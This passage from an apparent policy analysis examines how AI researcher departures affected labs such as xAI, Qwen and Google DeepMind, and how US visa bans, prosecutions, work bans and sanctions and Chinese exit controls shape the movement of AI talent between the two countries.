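The departures should not be blamed for all five months. xAI had itself laid off or fired some of the 50. Musk said in March that xAI was "not built right the first time around", which suggests that he wanted to rebuild it. The company was also adjusting to new owners, and had lost its general counsel, finance chief and head of product engineering in the past year, according to Fortune (2026). Governments were investigating sexual images that Grok had made of people without their consent. With these problems,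 xAI might well have fallen behind even if all its founders had stayed.

xAI regained about three points between April and August, after the last of its founders had left, which is hard to explain if they were irreplaceable. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, counted xAI as one of only six companies at the frontier. xAI still had Musk's money and its chips, and a state that targeted only a rival's researchers would also leave the rival its money and chips.

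### A forecast about Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen team is the best case for testing a prediction, because someone estimated at the time how long the departures would delay its work. Lin Junyang, who had led the project since 2022, resigned in early March 2026. Yu Bowen, the head of post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant), left the same day. The head of Qwen's coding models had already joined Meta in January, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*. *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) names another core contributor, Kaixin Li, who also posted a farewell message.

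KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* quotes an investor who predicted that if the group really left, Qwen could fall behind by "at least six months to a year" while Alibaba rebuilt the team. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison hoped that Qwen 3.5 would not be the team's last release.

So far, the investor has been wrong. Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max on August 2. If the departures delayed it by six months, Alibaba would have released a model that good in early February without them. But its best model in February, Qwen 3.5 Plus, scored nine points lower.

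There is little sign that Qwen would have improved faster if Lin had stayed, though it is possible. Qwen's score rose by 9.2 points between February and August, compared with 2.4 points in the seven months before. Moonshot, one of its main Chinese competitors, gained 9.1 points between January and July. If the departures slowed Qwen at all, they did not make it fall behind Moonshot.

One reason may be that Alibaba already had people ready to take over. Willison had heard, but could not confirm, that Lin left after Alibaba put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge. Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, cites a source who blamed the departure on Alibaba's practice of having teams compete on the same project. Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, another prominent researcher. This practice wastes some effort and evidently frustrates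 people, but it also gives the company someone else who can lead the work if one leader leaves.

### Google was slipping before its stars left

No company lost as many famous researchers in 2026 as Google DeepMind. David Silver, who led its work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left early in the year to start a company. In June, Shazeer went to OpenAI and Jumper went to Anthropic, where two of his colleagues from the protein-structure project AlphaFold followed him (Fortune, 2026). On August 5, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The same day, Google announced that Jeff Dean, another leader of the Gemini project, was leaving to start a company with three other senior researchers.

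Many people took this as proof that Google was losing. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) described doubts about Google's ability to stay at the frontier after the June departures. In August, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) went further, referring to DeepMind's "long term failure".

The scores are evidence that Google's decline began before the June departures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.6 points behind the best model in February, but by May, a month before Shazeer and Jumper left, Google's newest model was 7.3 points behind. Part of that gap is because Google released only Flash models, its smaller and cheaper line, from May to August. Researchers may have left because Google was falling behind.

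Google then recovered quickly. On September 30, eight weeks after Dean's exit, it released Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch's scores end in August and so don't include the model, but it matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index and put Google back in the top three, according to DemandSphere (2026). Google had presumably done most of the work on Gemini 4 before Dean left. Its 2027 models will be a much better test of whether it could replace these people, and Kan and colleagues may still be right about the long term.

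### From OpenAI to Tencent, and from Alibaba to Meta

Yao Shunyu made the best-known recent move from an American lab to a Chinese one. He took his first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Princeton, and joined OpenAI in August 2024. There he was a core contributor to Operator and Deep Research, two early AI agents, according to Tech Buzz China (2026). In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent announced that he was its chief AI scientist. Caixin Global (2026) reported that he also took charge of Tencent's departments for language models and AI infrastructure, at age 28.

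Tencent gained someone who knew how a leading American lab works, and it gave him far more authority than he could have expected at OpenAI. Four months later it released Hy3 preview, its strongest model until then. The model was about as good as the top Chinese models but behind the American leaders, according to OODA Loop's *Tencent unveils first flagship AI model with former OpenAI researcher at helm*. Epoch's data don't include Hy3 or any earlier Tencent model, so we can't measure Tencent's improvement on the same scale. Four months is also a short time to rebuild a research organisation, and some of the work on Hy3 probably began before he arrived.

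Yao may have done more for Tencent by reorganising it and attracting other researchers. He reviewed its teams, and Tian Yonglong, another former OpenAI researcher, was due to take over its work on models that handle both images and text. According to Cheng in *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*, the previous head, who had come from Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, had reportedly resigned. Hiring a star researcher can therefore lead some existing staff to leave.

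OpenAI showed no sign of slowing after Yao left. It set three new records on Epoch's index in roughly the four months after Tencent announced his appointment. The move mattered more to Tencent, which got a new leader for its whole program, than to OpenAI, which lost one able researcher among many.

Researchers also move in the other direction. The head of Qwen's coding models left Alibaba for Meta, which gained knowledge of how Alibaba trains coding models, but Alibaba's next models still improved. Neither case suggests that losing one researcher to a company across the Pacific noticeably slows a lab.

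### Why governments can't easily use poaching

Most of the moves above were between American companies. When Meta hires from OpenAI, or OpenAI from Google, the United States gains no advantage over China. A company hires the people it finds most useful, who often work for a nearby competitor, and it has no reason to care whose loss would hurt China most. A government could subsidise offers to researchers at Chinese labs, but some of the money would go to people American companies wanted to hire anyway.

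The target can also match the offer, but the expense alone could slow its research. Suppose a lab keeps ten top researchers by paying each of them $75 million more a year, the yearly equivalent of Meta's largest reported offers. If the $750 million comes out of a research compute budget of $5 billion, the lab loses 15 percent of its compute, and its research slows by about 9 percent with *a* at 0.4. Losing the ten would slow it by 13 percent if they supplied 30 percent of its labour. Offers that everyone refuses could therefore cause most of the slowdown that losing the researchers would. They wouldn't work nearly as well against a lab that has plenty of money but can't buy enough chips, which is how Anthropic describes Chinese companies.

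Many people won't move at any realistic price. Silver and Dean preferred to start their own companies, and Silver's raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, so no employer's offer was likely to tempt him. Chinese researchers now have weaker professional reasons to live in America. A Chinese student at Princeton told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too". ByteDance, Ant Group and other Chinese companies had recruiting booths at the San Diego conference where the reporters met such students. Others want to stay in America but are anxious about their visas. Making those visas secure would probably cost the United States much less than outbidding Tencent. Even when a Chinese lab's staff want to leave, China can now refuse some of them permission to go.

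Recruits don't always stay. Google paid billions to get Shazeer back and then lost him to OpenAI. A government that paid for a Chinese researcher's move would take the same risk. If the researcher later went home, a Chinese lab would regain its expert, along with several years of American experience.

That last risk is greater for whichever country is ahead. A researcher who moves from a leading lab to a follower can tell new colleagues which approaches work and which don't, as Yao presumably could at Tencent. Someone who moves the other way brings useful skills but usually fewer secrets. If both countries compete freely for each other's staff, the follower should learn more from each hire, and the leader can gain more overall only by hiring more or better researchers.

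## Policy studies: visas, prosecutions, sanctions and work bans

The United States has tried to keep know-how from reaching China by refusing visas to students, prosecuting scientists, imposing sanctions and forbidding Americans to work for advanced Chinese chipmakers. Economists have studied the period of visa restrictions and prosecutions most closely, and found measurable harm to American science but little sign of a slowdown in China. The work ban disrupted Chinese chip companies, but a similar ban on working for Chinese AI companies would cover few of their researchers.

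Refusing a visa denies a student American training that might later have benefited China. A work ban removes people already helping Chinese companies. Prosecutions punish theft, but fear of them can also push scientists who would have stayed in America to move to China, which is roughly what happened to Qian Xuesen.

### Qian Xuesen

In 1950 American officials came to suspect Qian, the Caltech rocket scientist, of communism and espionage. They took away his security clearance, which made him want to go home, and then refused for five years to let him leave. They lifted the travel ban on August 4, 1955, in exchange for American pilots captured in the Korean War, according to Caltech. Dan Kimball, a Navy official who had tried for years to keep Qian in the country, called it "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

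RADII's *It's Not Rocket Science, Except When it is* recounts that Qian founded the Institute of Mechanics in Beijing, directed work on the first Long March rockets and supervised the launch of China's first satellite in 1970. He could still train engineers and run a large program after five years away from secret work, though officials may have hoped that the gap would make his knowledge useless.

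A 1998 briefing by the US Defense Intelligence Agency gave a different explanation, claiming that Qian had worked on the Titan missile and taken its technology to China. Aftergood (2008) points out in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret* that this is impossible, because the government signed the first Titan contract in October 1955, after Qian had left.

People remember Qian because he was so successful. Many other scientists went back to China without transforming its weapons programs, and China also got missiles and advisers from the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. China would probably have built rockets without him, though more slowly. American officials had reason to worry, since Qian knew a lot about military rocketry. But he taught at Caltech for five years without access to secrets, and that arrangement might have lasted if officials hadn't treated him as an enemy. In 1955 he told a reporter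 that he had no reason to return to the United States.

### Refusing visas to students

In May 2020 President Trump barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas. According to the University of Massachusetts (2020), the ban covers people who have studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian technology also serves the army. The White House argued that China uses some postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". President Biden kept the ban.

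Applicants can be refused without having done anything wrong. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* describes students who flew in with valid visas and had to turn back. The government had not published its criteria, and the students thought border officers were judging them partly by their undergraduate universities. The PIE News reported that a doctoral student who worked on AI in transportation visited family in China and couldn't get a visa to return for the rest of her fifth year.

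CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated that the ban would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 percent of the Chinese students who start American graduate programs in science and technology. CSET had low confidence in this range, which it based on data from before the ban. The American Council on Education later told The PIE News that only a small number of students seemed to be affected, so the true figure may be much lower.

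Suppose the ban blocks 4,000 students a year. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 87 percent of Chinese students who earn American science and engineering doctorates stay in the United States. If the blocked students had stayed at the same rate, about 3,500 would have worked in the United States and about 500 would have taken their training elsewhere. The United States would then lose about seven researchers for every one it denied to another country.

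The real ratio is probably less bad than that. Many of the 4,000 would have come for a master's degree, and people from universities with military ties may be more likely to go home. Refusing a visa can also prevent theft during a student's stay, which is not included in the calculation. But the ban would have to stop some very damaging people to make up for losing so many useful ones, and the government has not published evidence that it does.

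### Where the students went instead

Students can also decide not to apply. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used public online CVs to compare ethnically Chinese students with other students as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States. Those who started one became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. In both cases they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country.

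This is a problem for a policy of denying China training, because a student who goes to Toronto or London can learn much the same things and still go home afterwards. The United States would need Britain, Canada and Australia to adopt similar rules, but their universities have strong reasons to welcome the students it turns away. Most of the deterred students did not stay in China, however, so China did not simply gain the students the United States lost.

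The study period ends before the 2020 ban, so Flynn and colleagues measured the general climate, including ordinary visa trouble, and can't say where the people blocked by the ban went. Ethnically Chinese students who were not from China also became less likely to come, even though no policy at the time targeted them. The most likely reason is that they felt unwelcome, and a government can't easily limit that feeling to the people it worries about.

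### Visa policy in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would revoke the visas of many Chinese students, especially those with links to the Communist Party or in sensitive fields. Three months later, President Trump said 600,000 Chinese students were welcome, more than twice the number already in the country. By then more than 6,000 foreign students of all nationalities had lost their legal status, according to UNC Media Hub's *Cut off from opportunity*.

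Other measures affected Chinese students without singling them out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *International Students Are Critical to U.S. Innovation* explains that the administration tried to stop Harvard from enrolling any foreign students, partly by accusing it of coordinating with the Chinese Communist Party. A judge blocked the attempt within days. Global Neighbours' *U.S. Visa Curbs Leave Chinese Students in Limbo* reports that a Chinese student who had just finished a master's degree at Harvard still feared for her work permit and worried that other universities might be targeted next.

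In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The stated aim was to protect American workers. The fee hardly matters to a company that offers a researcher tens of millions of dollars, but a university or a small startup may not be able to pay it. Officials later said it did not apply to students already in the country who switched to a work visa, which spared most Chinese graduates of American universities.

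A rule that took effect on September 15, 2026 may matter more for AI. Foreign students could previously stay as long as their course took, but now they get four years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump*. American doctorates often take five or six years, so a student who starts one can't be sure of being allowed to finish it. The number of visas issued to Chinese students had already fallen sharply by August.

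The enrollment figures are harder to interpret. The Daily Herald's *How foreign student enrollment is shifting in the U.S.* cites a survey in which the number of new foreign students fell by 17 percent in autumn 2025. PBS's *Foreign enrollment at U.S. colleges holds steady despite Trump's visa crackdown* reports that the total barely changed because most students had arrived in earlier years, but that DePaul University in Chicago had almost 62 percent fewer international graduate students. Higher Ed Dive reported that the number of Chinese students had been falling since the pandemic and was down to about 277,000 in 2023–24. China also has fewer people of college age than it used to. Visa policy therefore explains only part of the decline, and none of these counts separates out the few thousand doctoral students who might go on to work on frontier AI.

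### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage, the theft of trade secrets for a foreign government. It justified the focus on China by saying that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state (*Information About the Department of Justice’s China Initiative*, 2021). That figure measures allegations and partly reflects where prosecutors chose to look. Still, few people doubt that Chinese companies and agencies have stolen American technology. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, treats theft by insiders as part of an organised Chinese system but accepts that most movement of talent is legitimate and even useful.

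In practice, Xie and colleagues explain, the academic cases mainly targeted scientists of Chinese origin who had failed to disclose links with Chinese institutions when they applied for grants. The government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases of all kinds by December 2021 and found that courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants, with many cases still open. The department dropped the program's name in early 2022 but continued some of the work.

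The best-known academic case was against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. After Chen's arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year later, but Chen left semiconductor research for fluid dynamics. The US government lost a leading scientist's work in a field where it wanted to beat China, without any loss to China.

### How many scientists left

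Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying again. Junior faculty and grant holders were the most likely to consider leaving. The survey probably exaggerates the problem, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, because frightened people had more reason to answer it. An earlier survey cited by Flynn and colleagues is more convincing because it had a comparison group. In that survey, about 51 percent of Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of non-Chinese scientists.

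*Reverse Brain Drain*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford center that studies China's economy, tracks actual departures by counting scientists of Chinese descent who moved their affiliation from the United States to another country. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent. Departures increased by 75 percent after the China Initiative began.

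The Initiative didn't cause all of that increase, because departures were already rising. If they had continued to grow at their earlier rate after 2018, about 1,800 people would have left in 2021. About 800 more than that left, and perhaps 540 of those 800 went to China. The pandemic and China's growing research budgets may account for some of the extra departures. Life scientists made up the largest group, so the number of extra AI researchers China gained was probably small.

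A few of the people who left were important to AI. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer vision center at UCLA, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and he now heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A popular article on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending him back. Zhu may have had other reasons to go, and one professor's move is weak evidence of what researchers did on average.

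More than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for jobs in China in the first eight months of 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the magazine that she worried most about the tacit knowledge they took with them, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking, but she thought the loss of future students might be the larger problem in the end.

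Universities kept hiring professors of Chinese descent. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) identified 1,078 in US computer science departments, about half of whom had started since 2018. The paper interprets this as a sign that tensions had driven out older professors. But a list of current professors doesn't include those who left, so the figure could just as well reflect heavy hiring during a boom in computer science.

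### What happened to research in each country

Several teams have compared scientists' work before and after tensions rose. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, looked at investigations that ran alongside the China Initiative and were conducted by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), matched 6,926 American scientists who had Chinese coauthors with 13,685 whose foreign coauthors all came from other countries. Flynn and colleagues measured output in both the United States and China.

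| Study | Scientists who faced the tensions | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and colleagues | In the US, with collaborators in China | In the US, with collaborators in other countries | Output fell, especially counted by citations |
| Li and colleagues | In the US, with coauthors in China | In the US, with coauthors in other countries | 17.5% less federal funding; 92% still publishing at the end of 2021, against 95% |
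| Flynn and colleagues | In the US, ethnically Chinese | In the US, not ethnically Chinese | Output 2–6% lower; 7% more likely to stop publishing |
| Flynn and colleagues | In China, relying on American research | In China, relying on British research | No significant fall in output |

The last row matters most to a state that wants to slow a rival. Chinese scientists cited less American work after 2016, and recent American papers lost 10 to 12 percent of their share of Chinese references. Yet the Chinese scientists who had relied on American research published as much as before. They may have found substitutes, or a drop in publications may take longer to show up.

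In the fields that the medical research investigations hit hardest, China and the United States both published less in 2019 and 2020 than the rest of the world did, according to SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*. This is some evidence that cutting ties slows China, but in this case it also slowed the United States.

Many American scientists coped by changing research topics. Li and colleagues found that those who moved to new topics lost no significant federal funding compared with similar scientists, while those who kept their old topics lost more. But changing topics did not help in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware. A specialist who leaves a strategic field to avoid suspicion also stops contributing to it, which the funding figures don't measure.

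The direct loss to an AI company would be small. Suppose 42 percent of an American program's researchers are of Chinese origin, about the same share as among NeurIPS authors in the United States, and each becomes 2 to 6 percent less productive. With *a* at 0.4 in the labour and compute formula, research slows by one to four days a year. Company researchers don't need federal grants, so even this estimate may be too high. Losing future recruits would hurt a company more, but only after several years.

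The fear caused by a campaign like this also fades slowly, so a government can't immediately undo the effects by ending the campaign. In Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*, Junming Huang, one of Xie's coauthors, said that scientists' attitudes took about a year to change after the Initiative began and that recovery would take longer.

### Google's stolen chip secrets

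The case against Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, had a much stronger basis than the disclosure cases. From May 2022, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and founded another, Zhisuan, which planned to train large AI models.

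A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the theft "a calculated breach of trust". Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would. The evidence instead pointed to an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

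Ding faced up to ten years in prison on each remaining count. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing.

Prosecuting Ding probably did little to delay China. Zhisuan was a new company that planned to copy and improve Google's system, and it had nothing close to a frontier program. The prosecution also came after Ding had copied files for about a year. If anyone in China had received them, convicting him would not have recovered the knowledge. Google could have achieved more by noticing the first uploads.

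The case may deter other insiders, although a sentence of less than a year is mild compared with what a successful theft could be worth. It probably frightened innocent scientists less than the China Initiative did, since most people know they haven't copied a thousand of their employer's files, while a mistake on a grant form is much easier to make. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 84 percent of those who wanted to avoid federal grants feared legal trouble if they made such a mistake.

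### The chip work ban of October 2022

In October 2022 the United States barred "US persons" from helping to develop or produce advanced chips in China without a licence. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone else living in the United States. The ban applies even if the work involves no American goods. Such limits on individuals' work had previously applied only to weapons of mass destruction, according to K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls on Semiconductor, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2022).

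The ban gave the United States unusual power over senior people in a rival industry. Cao explains in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that several top executives of Chinese chip companies had worked in America and become citizens before going back. In *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, Gordon (2022) wrote that hundreds of executives might have to choose between their citizenship and their job.

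Companies reacted within days. The Chinese equipment maker Naura and the Dutch company ASML suspended American employees from the affected work, Mezha.Media reported. The memory chip maker YMTC asked its American staff to leave, according to Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave*. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, who held a US passport, had stepped down just before the rule came out, reportedly because of pressure from Washington. Semiconductor Digest reported that employees, including senior managers, resigned from several other Chinese chip companies.

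No official count of the departures seems to exist. "Hundreds" was an estimate of how many people might be affected, and TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working for Chinese semiconductor* later reported that the ban would probably affect fewer Americans than first feared. Some were allowed to keep their jobs. Others may have given up their US citizenship, which would have let their Chinese employers keep them.

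The companies were in trouble at first. YMTC apparently warned Chinese officials that its operations were in jeopardy, according to The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022). Shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, fell 9.3 percent in three days, and one analyst halved his forecast for its 2023 growth, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* (2022).

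Most of this had little to do with the departing staff. The same rules also restricted chips and chipmaking machines, and American suppliers withdrew their support from YMTC at the same time. When a factory loses its engineers and its equipment suppliers in one week, nobody can tell how much damage each loss did. The killings in Iran raise the same problem because they coincided with bombing.

The industry's recovery suggests that losing its American staff was not decisive. Less than a year after the ban, SMIC made an advanced processor for a new Huawei phone, which surprised many people in Washington. YMTC also stayed in business. Both companies might have advanced faster with their American staff, and The China Project notes that Huawei took more than two years to feel the full effect of earlier controls. But SMIC could hardly have made that processor if losing these people had stopped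 an essential step of production, as in Kremer's O-ring model.

### Would a work ban slow Chinese AI companies?

A work ban takes people away from a rival, but the country that imposes it gains them only if they choose to return. It also punishes people for jobs that were legal when they took them. The security argument for a ban is that no American citizen should help a rival build technology its army will use. This argument is fairly strong for advanced chips, because only a few companies can make them and few people have the experience.

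Rehman's proposal to extend the ban to Chinese AI companies would reach far fewer key researchers. A Chinese citizen who studied in America on a student visa and went home is not a US person. Few of DeepSeek's researchers have spent long in the United States, and most of those who studied or worked there probably never became citizens or permanent residents. Losing five researchers who were no better than their colleagues would have little effect on the company.

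The ban might do more to stop new moves. An American citizen at OpenAI with an offer from Tencent would have to turn it down or give up their citizenship. But a Chinese citizen on a work visa is no longer a US person after moving to China, so the ban would not stop the people Chinese companies find easiest to recruit. It could even weaken some researchers' ties to the United States by discouraging them from applying for citizenship or permanent residence, since either would limit where they could work later.

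### Sanctions on people and institutions

Sanctions can freeze a person's assets, cut them off from banks and make it illegal for Americans to deal with them. The United States has sanctioned weapons scientists. In 2019 it sanctioned 14 people connected to SPND, the Iranian defence research organisation, partly to discourage others from working there. There is no good evidence that this delayed Iran's weapons work. A scientist who lives in Tehran, has no money abroad and works on a secret project would lose little from American sanctions except the chance to travel or work elsewhere. Losing that chance could make the scientist more likely to stay.

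In AI, the United States has mainly sanctioned organisations. On October 19, 2026, it sanctioned Ding's company Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that runs startup programs, and three of MiraclePlus's funds, according to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). A 2023 law requires the president to punish foreigners who take part in or benefit from serious theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in the five organisations. This could make it harder for MiraclePlus to raise American money, but it does not remove anyone from Chinese laboratories.

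Sanctions can affect researchers who have nothing to do with theft. In March 2026, NeurIPS, whose foundation is based in California, announced that it would reject papers from any institution under American sanctions, including Huawei and SMIC. Several senior Chinese researchers resigned from their conference roles, and a Chinese computing society urged its members to stay away, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). China's largest federation of scientists and engineers then announced a boycott, as The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported.

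NeurIPS reversed the policy on March 27, after only a few days. It apologised and said it had issued the policy in error, Baptista of Reuters reported. The organisers had linked to a government page that covered more sanctions than they had to follow, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. They went back to excluding only institutions on a narrower list. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) describes anger still spreading through Chinese universities three weeks later.

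The policy would have done little to slow Huawei if it had survived. Huawei's researchers could still have read every NeurIPS paper, while American researchers would have lost an easy way to find out what Huawei was doing. A Chinese boycott would have hurt the conference far more, because so many of its authors work in China. Some of those authors might have taken their best papers to Chinese conferences, where fewer Americans would have seen them.

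## What China's travel controls on its own AI researchers show

While the United States was trying to keep American know-how away from China, China began restricting its own researchers. In early 2025, officials advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States. By September 2026, some reportedly needed permission for any foreign trip, as did some of their spouses and children. The Chinese government evidently values these people, but the controls would look much the same if it mainly wanted to protect secrets or control companies.

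### From advice to permission

In early March 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, officials feared that travellers might leak sensitive information, that American companies might acquire valuable technology, and that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already turned down an invitation to an AI summit in Paris.

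The first controls at DeepSeek followed within weeks. NDTV reported that DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave China without approval. The Decoder could not confirm whether the company or the government had ordered this.

Later articles disagree about the date. A May 2026 article in The Next Web places the first DeepSeek controls "earlier this year", while The Cryptonomist (2026) mentions a Bloomberg report from December 2025 about restrictions on some DeepSeek executives. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* described the passport confiscations in March 2025, so that is the right date for them. If there was a report in December, it must have concerned a later measure.

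On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that selected AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their trips. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (ThePrint, 2026) reports that officials were choosing people by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

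| Reported or in force | Measure | How it is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Officials advise AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States | Press report |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek's owner holds key employees' passports | Press reports |
| March 2026 | China bars founders of the startup Manus from leaving | Press reports |
| May 2026 | Selected staff at private AI companies need approval to travel | Unnamed sources |
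| July 1, 2026 | Investors may not transfer controlled technology by sending technical staff abroad | Published regulation |
| September 15, 2026 | Ministries may bar people who break technology export rules from leaving | Published regulation |
| September 28, 2026 | Some spouses and children need approval to travel | Unnamed sources |

### What the regulations allow

The July regulation, which covers Chinese investment abroad, bars investors from using that investment to transfer technology whose export China prohibits or restricts. CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* (2026) explains that "transfer" includes sending technical staff abroad, arranging for people to work there, and giving guidance or training across borders. An engineer can still move to a Singapore office if the work involves no controlled technology.

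The September regulation covers everyone who enters or leaves China. Article 4 lets ministries stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Other bans under the article last from six months to three years, but this one has no fixed limit, according to DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation*. The authorities must normally give written reasons, but not if doing so could affect national security, so a researcher could be banned indefinitely without being told why.

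Lawyers and other specialists disagree about how broad this power is. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), by the Japanese export control organisation CISTEC, treats Article 4 as a clear legal basis for a ban on anyone who may threaten national security, even if they have broken no specific rule. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers, think a ban requires the person to have committed a violation and can't be based solely on their job or employer. The wording supports Song and Guan. Article 4 concerns what people have done, whereas Prior describes a power to stop people whose expertise threatens industrial security.

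Neither regulation creates the approval system that Bloomberg's sources describe. Article 4 doesn't cover a DeepSeek researcher who has broken no rule, or that researcher's ten-year-old child. Officials may be relying on older laws or on pressure from employers. An employee whose company keeps their passport can't leave the country, even if no ministry has issued a ban.

The regulations could also stop trips that they don't forbid, because companies will want to be careful. Song and Guan advise companies to set controls on core technical staff before they travel abroad and to review the plans of anyone who intends to join a foreign competitor. China's immigration agency says the September rules won't restrict normal travel, according to the state newspaper Global Times in *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026).

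### How a whole company almost got away

Two Chinese nationals founded the AI agent company Manus in Beijing and later moved its headquarters to Singapore, partly to avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese technology. In December 2025 Meta tried to buy it for about $2 billion. China investigated, barred two co-founders from leaving the country and, in April 2026, ordered Meta to unwind the deal.

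For Beijing, this was worse than ordinary poaching because an American company would have gained both the technology and much of the team. Keeping the founders in China could not erase what their colleagues in Singapore knew, but it presumably gave the government some power over a company that had moved its headquarters out of reach.

The July regulation makes this route much harder. According to Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026), moving Chinese technology into a Singapore or Cayman Islands company now counts as an outbound investment, and officials can review it on national security grounds. The rules also cover individual investors. China's cabinet, the State Council, approved them in April, the month regulators blocked the Manus deal.

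The travel controls began before Meta's offer for Manus, since High-Flyer was already holding DeepSeek employees' passports nine months earlier. Bloomberg's sources said in May that the approval system wasn't necessarily linked to Manus. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that the Manus deal had increased officials' fear of losing technology and talent, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The deal therefore probably sped up and widened existing controls.

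### What exit controls do to a rival's options

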